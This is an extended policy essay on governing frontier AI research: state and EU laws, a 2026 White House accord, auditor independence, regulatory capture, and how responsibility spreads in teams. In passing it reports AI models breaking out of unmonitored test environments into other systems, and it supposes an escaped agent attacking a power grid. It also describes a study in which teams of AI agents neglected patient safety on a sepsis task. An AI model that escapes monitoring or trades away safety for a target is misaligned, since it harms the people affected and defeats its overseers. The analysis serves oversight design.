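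The California results are good evidence that state inspectors can make ordinary workplaces safer without ruining them, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Those inspectors could recognize an unguarded saw, while an inspector in an AI laboratory may have to judge whether a model is hiding something. Injuries are also common enough to count, but nobody can run an experiment on catastrophes. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to measure its success by smaller failures, such as the number of test environments that had an unintended internet connection.

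American chemical companies tried regulating themselves. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. The industry feared tougher laws and wanted to regain the public's trust, so its American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a scheme that committed all its members to codes of conduct on safety and pollution. In its early years, the scheme had no outside checks or real penalties.

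Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using pollution figures that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Plants whose owners had joined the scheme reduced their pollution more slowly than the others. King and Lenox suspected that without penalties, poor performers could join to benefit from the scheme's reputation and change little.

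Later research on accidents was more encouraging. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds, though their estimate depends on statistical assumptions about why companies joined. The two findings are compatible, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may well keep the promises that also benefit them. If so, AI companies will do more to prevent the theft of their models, which would harm the companies themselves, than to limit the speed of their research.

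Self-regulation has worked better when backed by a strong regulator. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute graded each plant and made chief executives hear their grades in front of their peers. But the federal nuclear regulator could also close a plant, and in 1987 it closed one in Pennsylvania where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left. The board probably took the institute's criticism more seriously because the regulator had already closed the plant.

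### Whom the present rules bind

In the United States, state legislatures acted before Congress. California passed SB 53 first, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. These laws determine which models they cover mostly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

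| | Whom it binds | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
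| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; protect it from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's law is similar to California's, which Ziosi describes as trusting companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The reports are also meant to give legislators enough evidence to write better laws later.

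The approach makes sense for a new technology, but California's penalties are tiny for a large company. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A European fine for the same company could reach $1.5 billion.

The EU also has a code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. Developers who sign agree to write a safety framework, report on each model to the Commission, and report incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities within five days, whereas OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers who don't sign must still obey the Act.

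The Act has a large gap for research accidents because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the code, developers should assess risks while building a model they plan to sell in Europe. But a company that builds a model purely for its own research, as OpenAI did with the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, may never come under these rules. SB 53 is better here because it requires large developers to say how they manage the risks of using models internally, though it doesn't set a standard for how secure that use must be.

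None of these laws puts a duty on individual engineers. They require the developer to publish, test and report, and they fine the developer if it doesn't. California protects some employees who report a danger but doesn't oblige anyone to report one. In Britain, by contrast, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires every employee to take reasonable care for the health and safety of other people her work might affect.

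It makes sense to aim the law at companies because they, unlike engineers, can buy better laboratories, and because an engineer who fears a fine has a reason to hide her mistake. But a company can act only through its staff. When a law requires a company to report an incident within 15 days, one employee has to notice the incident and another has to decide whether it counts, and the law lets the company choose who they are.

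The United States had no comparable federal law at the beginning of December 2026. In June President Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress did only that, American companies would have fewer duties than they have now.

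### The White House accord

Trump preferred an agreement to a law. On 29 September 2026, after a summer of accidents, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The "super intelligence" in its name is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

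- Staff who build and run a model monitor its abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure it doesn't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff, the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

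This is a sensible design, and unlike the June order it covers training as well as release. Three groups would be responsible for finding an unmonitored test environment like the one OpenAI was using in July. The auditor would also report directly to the board committee, so executives couldn't easily keep bad news from it.

But the accord creates no legal duties. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to break into other systems.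 Two of the four layers consist of people who work for those executives.

The accord had no dates at first. A government task force on AI began work in October and told companies to report incidents, with the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. In early December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

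| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan points out that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The standards are also the company's own, at least at first, so an auditor might find that the company had followed them but say little about whether they were good enough.

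### Who pays the auditor

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this could matter a great deal.

Large factories in Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half of 473 factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

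Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and dust in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to honest firms joining the experiment. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

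The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the source of the auditors' pay and how much from the repeat measurements. But its results agree with the experiments on American auditors, who were more lenient even towards an imaginary client. Most auditors in Gujarat also seem to have produced the readings their clients wanted, which suggests that the leniency isn't limited to a few crooks.

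AI auditors may be under more pressure than the auditors in Gujarat were. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that loses one client loses a large part of its market. Its judgements are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke, so lenient judgements are easier to defend. However, AI audits will get far more public attention than factory audits in Surat, and an auditor who approves a laboratory shortly before a disaster will be ruined. Fear of ruin gave accountants the same reason to be careful, but it didn't prevent Arthur Andersen's collapse.

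The signatories could copy the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let a body that none of them controls assign the auditors, with a second team repeating a random sample of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult because only a few organisations have the skills, and some of those already work for one of the companies. Even so, rotating three or four auditors among six companies would be better than letting each company keep the auditor it prefers.

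Honest audits would also show the state's own inspectors where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and the same colleagues doubled the number of inspections at some factories and made the extra visits random. Compliance barely improved, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen. With so few AI companies, inspectors can visit all of them, but they will still have to choose which of thousands of experiments to examine.

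### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's November essay would turn much of the accord into law. He proposes five elements for a federal act, which Stanton sets out:

- A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
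- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can do AI research would be one way to do this.
- A further rule would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei's plan would also let the government block, through a defined procedure, a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. For anyone worried about research accidents, this is the most important difference from the laws in California and Europe, because officials could stop experiments that would never reach customers.

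Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account that the company had shown lawmakers the confidential draft. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

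Requiring officials to show that a risk is clearly imminent before they intervene would put the burden of proof on them, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. The evidence is usually incomplete during an experiment, and by the time a risk is clearly imminent, the model may already have left the laboratory.

Anthropic's draft also let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests this isn't enough protection. Factories there could put pressure on an auditor without linking the fee to a reading, because they could hire someone else the following year.

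Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill before Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that other safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company said it would revise the bill. The November essay proposes a broader blocking power and would make federal law mostly a minimum that states can add to. Critics apparently improved the proposal, which they could do only because somebody had leaked it.

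### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. In Sacks's version, VandeHei and Allen report, the big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits but small companies can't. He thinks the plan would be especially bad for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

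A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, and a law can exempt the start-up. SB 53 largely does this by applying most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A small company's model can still be dangerous, though. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

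Sacks is also an interested party, because the administration he advises had chosen self-policing. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Sacks may still be right about start-ups, and Amodei about the danger, whatever their motives.

Karpf (2026) also raises the issue of self-interest in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone down equally might preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf wants to stop entrusting people like Amodei with so much power, whereas Sacks wants fewer rules.

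Regulatory capture is a strong objection to letting companies write the rules, but a weak objection to having rules at all. One test of a proposal is whether it would restrict its author. A waiting period before a new model may help build its successor would often delay the leading company first, and a power to block research could halt Anthropic's own work, so those parts of the proposal seem sincere. The clause letting companies pay their evaluators, however, would have benefited Anthropic.

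An agency can also fall under an industry's influence even when honest people wrote the law. Officials rely on companies for information and may want to work for them later. AI has so few experts that movement between government and companies is hard to avoid. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. A waiting period before officials could join companies they had regulated would help, but it would also make officials harder to recruit.

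### What officials know

Officials usually know less than the engineers whose work they oversee. This is the most serious practical objection to relying on the state, since regulators who don't understand the experiments they review may stop harmless ones or approve dangerous ones.

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator has too few specialists. The Federal Aviation Administration didn't have enough to check every part of a new airliner, so the law allowed it to authorise Boeing's own employees to do much of the checking. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and important officials at the agency didn't know. The software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

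The agency could legally ground the plane at any time. But it needed someone who understood the software and was free to speak, and the people who understood it best worked for Boeing. California's approach to AI could fail in the same way if the state trusts the companies and can't afford to check what they say.

However, an official can oversee AI research without being as good as the engineers at building models. She can ask who may stop a run, whether the test environment has a route to the internet, and when staff last tested the emergency stop. She can also require the company to prove that an experiment is safe, which makes the company supply the knowledge she lacks. Embedded evaluators would narrow the knowledge gap further, because they could see the evidence before anyone summarised it. According to Amodei, Anthropic has started working with some, but evaluators whom a company admits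 voluntarily still depend on its goodwill.

Whistleblower protection matters to governments as well as employees, partly because it lets engineers safely warn regulators of dangers. Without it, officials may first learn of a danger from news reports.

### When the state is part of the danger

A government that oversees AI may also have strong reasons to want it, since ministers hope for economic growth and generals want better weapons. If one country slows its companies down, a rival country may catch up, so governments can face much the same pressure from competitors as the companies they regulate.

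Amodei proposes regulating AI in the United States while keeping advanced chips and the equipment for making them out of China, and protecting American models from theft. He argues that this would leave room for safety without losing the lead. Mowshowitz agrees that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That may be true if the precautions cause a delay of a few months, but it becomes less likely as the delay grows or the rival gets closer. Export controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety, which Amodei also wants.

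States have also run dangerous research themselves. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was two and a half times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. One member of the boat's crew died later that year.

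No private company was involved in the decision, and no rival firm was about to overtake the designers. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, soon had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power as well. Congress separated those roles only in 1974, when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI agency that built models for the army and inspected everyone else's would have the same conflict of interest. The EU's AI Act doesn't address this problem because it exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

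People harmed by a government may also struggle to get compensation from it. In 1947 a ship loaded with fertiliser from a federal aid programme exploded at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims couldn't sue the government for the way officials had planned the programme, and they had to wait for Congress to compensate them.

Voters can only punish a government for what they know about. In September 2026 a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish its plan for reviewing advanced models, and argued that such reviews need public oversight of the government (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). This seems right. Some details must stay secret to avoid helping attackers, but the government could publish its criteria for blocking a model and let a court or a committee of legislators examine the secret details.

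Elections are slow as well. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes how the companies' warnings met political resistance in Washington in September. VandeHei and Allen point out that there was still no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. AI companies trained several new models in that time. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but they don't take over until January 2027, and one academic Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

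These objections justify dividing the state's power between bodies with different interests, but they don't justify leaving companies unsupervised. A company also has a stake in its own research, and it answers to fewer people than a government does.

### What an international agreement would add

An American law can't bind a laboratory in Beijing, and a California law can't bind one in London unless that laboratory does business in the state. An international agreement would extend the rules to rivals abroad. A government might then accept a pause that it would refuse alone, because it could expect other governments to pause too.

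Several people called for an international agreement on AI in 2026. According to VandeHei and Allen, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call might keep China from mistaking the accident for an act of war.

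An agreement to limit AI research would need inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, the source of the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk. By contrast, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and together they destroyed 2,692 missiles.

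A country can hide AI research more easily than missiles but less easily than biological weapons. Training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Satellites can spot a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving chatbots. Inspectors would need some way to check that without learning the other country's secrets. Better algorithms may also eventually let researchers do the same work in smaller buildings, which would be harder to spot.

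Governments would also need the power to keep their side of the agreement. At the start of December 2026, no American law clearly allowed the federal government to halt a dangerous training run at a private company, so a president who promised other countries such a pause would have needed the companies to agree.

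## How responsibility is lost or shared among many people

If engineers, company leaders and governments all have a duty to prevent a catastrophe, each may leave it to the others. The same thing happens between colleagues in one company and between copies of an AI model working as a team.

### Many hands

When a large organisation causes harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible because so many people contribute to what it does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), calls this the problem of many hands. If a court punishes individuals, it may punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm. If it punishes only the organisation, it treats everyone inside as equally guilty or equally innocent.

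Thompson believes that investigators give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. He also thinks executives can be to blame for mistakes they didn't specifically foresee. If staff have strong incentives to finish quickly, a competent executive should expect them to skip some safety checks.

Describing the failure more precisely also helps to identify who is responsible. Nobody may be responsible for "the break-in at Hugging Face" as a whole, but somebody decided that tests would run without monitoring by default. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Many apparent voids in AI companies are probably cases of fragmented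 responsibility in which nobody has worked out who was responsible for what.

Even so, the damage from a large disaster can seem far greater than the blame people deserve for their individual mistakes, even when all that blame is added up. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance to look for faults in how the organisation works and get them fixed. If a disaster follows because the overseers neglected this job, everyone knows whom to blame. At Pirbright, nobody clearly had this job for the drains.

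Overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable. These requirements conflict because people learn most about an organisation by working there and making friends. An inspector who eats lunch with the engineers will hear more than one who visits twice a year, but she may find it harder to stop their project.

Without named overseers, people can easily disagree about who decides. Earlier research had found that software engineers saw product managers as the decision-makers. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs about the responsible use of generative AI. The managers mostly thought they were upholding standards their own leaders had set, and a sense that responsibility was spread among many people held them back. An engineer who leaves a danger to her product manager may therefore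 be relying on someone who is waiting for instructions. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed to them, though this is only a correlation, and the managers worked on products rather than on training frontier models.

### The student having a seizure

People can fail to act even when they have all noticed the same emergency. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One participant, actually a recording, said he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer and choke, begged for help and fell silent. The intercom let only one person speak at a time, so each student could hear him but couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

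| Other listeners the student believed there were | Reported the seizure before he fell silent | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought no one else was listening eventually went for help, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. Nobody who hadn't gone within three minutes went later. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Those who thought others were listening said this had made no difference to them, so people may not notice the effect in themselves.

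The victim's chances were better than these figures suggest. If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting by the time he falls silent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. The main difference was that the group took longer. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener would have gone for help about half the time, and a group of five not at all. A delay of a minute or two could matter a great deal when an AI agent has just got onto the internet, though it may not matter for a paper on fairness.

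Later research limits the finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* notes that the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that somebody intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts caught on security cameras in three countries. But this exception may not apply to an alarming test result, which is usually a few odd lines in a log, seen by engineers who may each be at home.

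The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. Employees were less willing to speak up about a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The same effect appeared in experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. It remained after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they expected it to help, so whistleblower protection alone probably won't remove it.

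### The volunteer's dilemma

Waiting for somebody else can also be a rational choice. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit a whole group. Suppose *n* engineers all see the same danger. Each gains *b* if anyone reports it, but anyone who reports it also loses *c*. An engineer on her own would report whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but in a group, each would prefer that a colleague did it.

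If the engineers are alike and can't coordinate, the stable outcome is that each stays silent with some probability *q*. An engineer who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who stays silent gets *b* unless all her *n* − 1 colleagues are silent too, so she can expect *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). At equilibrium these are equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. This gives:

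*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The chance that all *n* stay silent is *q*^*n*, which is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If reporting costs a tenth of what it is worth to each engineer, so that *c*/*b* is 0.1, the results are:

| Engineers who know | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Telling more people about a danger therefore makes silence more likely in this model. If a good anonymous channel cut an engineer's loss from reporting to a hundredth of the benefit, the chance that all ten engineers stayed silent would fall from 7.7% to 0.6%. Putting one engineer in charge of reporting works even better in theory, because she knows that nobody else will do it.

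Real people do better in large groups than the model predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often as groups grew, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. Some people behave unpredictably, and a large group needs only one of them to volunteer.

Some people also like to be the one who helps. In an experiment reported in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), everyone in a group except one member received $10, and any of them could pay to help that person. When helping cost $1 and the group would learn who had helped, 36% volunteered as soon as they could. When it cost $4 and was anonymous, only 15% did. Even at 15%, a group of ten has an 80% chance of including at least one immediate volunteer.

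That is encouraging, but giving up $4 is much easier than giving up a career. About 40% of the participants wouldn't pay $4 to help even when nobody else could, compared with about 20% when helping cost $1, and far fewer people would probably volunteer if it meant losing their jobs. Bergstrom and colleagues also point out that a few eager helpers aren't enough when a task needs many people. One engineer can report a bad test, but it would take hundreds refusing to work to slow down a whole company.

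### When anyone can stop the work

One response to bystanders staying silent is to let every engineer stop an experiment, but this makes it too easy to stop safe work. Suppose 20 engineers can each stop a safe training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it's unsafe. The chance that none of them stops it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the company stops safe runs about 64% of the time.

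The true figure would probably be lower, because engineers who look at the same data tend to make the same mistakes. But a company that lost two thirds of its runs to false alarms would soon take the power away, or the engineers would learn not to use it.

Requiring two engineers to agree would cut the false stops to 26%. This would reduce safety only a little if most of the team can see the danger, but if only one engineer has looked at the relevant records, it could prevent the only person who knows about the danger from stopping the work. It seems better to let one engineer stop the work briefly and require other people to decide whether it stays stopped. A false alarm would then delay the work by hours instead of weeks, so 64% false stops may be tolerable.

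### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

Teams of AI agents now do much of the work in an AI laboratory, and they can also leave problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. All were copies of the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models.

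In one task, the agents had to build a program to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less.

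In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. They had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change anyone's code. They also had the manager write a document setting out what safety required. The table shows the average change from an ordinary team, in percentage points.

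| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead made a large difference on the sepsis task and almost none on the other, where the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. The lead and the document together were the most reliable choice. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager didn't close the sepsis gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. This is some evidence that telling staff safety is everyone's job, as companies often do, isn't enough.

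Judging by the records, the lead may have helped because agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it missed sick patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is not the whole explanation.

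The study supports only limited conclusions about human teams, because the agents had no careers to protect and no boss to fear. It covered only Claude models, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported it. The safer programs also cost more, because catching more sepsis meant treating more patients. But the result is consistent with Thompson's advice to name an overseer and define the job precisely, and a company can try this with its own agents now.

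### The engineer who supervises agents

As AI agents take over the work, an engineer is less involved in each action and more involved in how the agents operate. Suppose she supervises 40 agents, and each makes 30 decisions a day that deserve two minutes of her attention apiece. Checking them all would take 40 hours a day, so it would be unfair to blame her for every bad decision.

She is still responsible, though, because she chooses what the agents can reach, which of their actions need approval, and what makes them stop. In Thompson's terms, she is one of the designers of an organisation, even if all its other members are software. If she gives 40 agents the company's passwords and goes home, she can't excuse herself by saying she never saw what they did with them.

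Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that blaming an AI system can shield the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. They argue that an AI system can't be responsible, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they think people's complaints about AI can still help investigators. For example, a worker who complains that the system gave her no way to intervene has probably found a place where the company took too much control away from people.

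The same reasoning applies to a safety lead that is an AI agent. It may find faults that no human would have time to find, but being dismissed, fined or questioned before a parliamentary committee would not matter to it, so a person has to answer for its work. That person is more likely to be a manager than a junior engineer, because managers usually decide how many agents each engineer supervises. If an executive doubles that number to save money, it becomes less reasonable to blame the engineer.

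### Making an executive personally liable

Britain tries to solve the problem of many hands in banking by requiring each senior manager to have a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. Regulators introduced this system, the Senior Managers Regime, in 2016, after the financial crisis had ruined several banks and very few of the people who ran them had faced any penalty. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager, but only if it proves that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

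In a case fairly close to an AI accident, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure the supplier was ready. An AI executive who accepted a contractor's word that a test environment was offline could face a similar charge under a similar law.

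The regime costs firms money. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that regulators want to abolish a requirement for firms to certify people in less senior roles, a change that would save the firms about £230 million a year, or roughly £1,650 per person. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, still describes the regime as a way to make senior managers accountable, and the proposals mostly affect people below them. This seems a sensible place to economise, because certifying 139,000 people comes close to making everyone responsible, which the regime was meant to avoid.

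American law can go further under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In the early 1970s, federal inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. They wrote to Acme's president, John Park, who left the problem to his staff. When inspectors found more signs of rats, prosecutors charged him personally. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975 because he had the authority to correct the problem and hadn't done so. He would have had a defence if he had been powerless to prevent it. His fine was $250, but some executives have gone to prison in later food and drug cases.

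The American doctrine makes it much harder for executives to escape responsibility by delegating. But it mainly applies to food, drugs and a few other areas, and Congress would have to write something like it into AI law. It can also seem harsh, because prosecutors don't have to show that the executive knew of the particular violation. The British standard of reasonable steps is probably a better model for AI, where even careful leaders will sometimes fail to foresee what a new system does. It would suit Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, who has a defined job but faces no legal penalty for doing it carelessly.

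Personal liability gives an executive a reason to stop dangerous work, but it may also discourage her from learning about risks, especially if the law punishes her only for those she knew about. Requiring her to take reasonable steps to prevent harm partly avoids this problem, because finding out about risks is one of those steps.

### Protecting pilots who admit mistakes

Aviation regulators faced the different problem of pilots hiding their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA.

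The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, which pilots probably wouldn't have written if reporting put their licences at risk.

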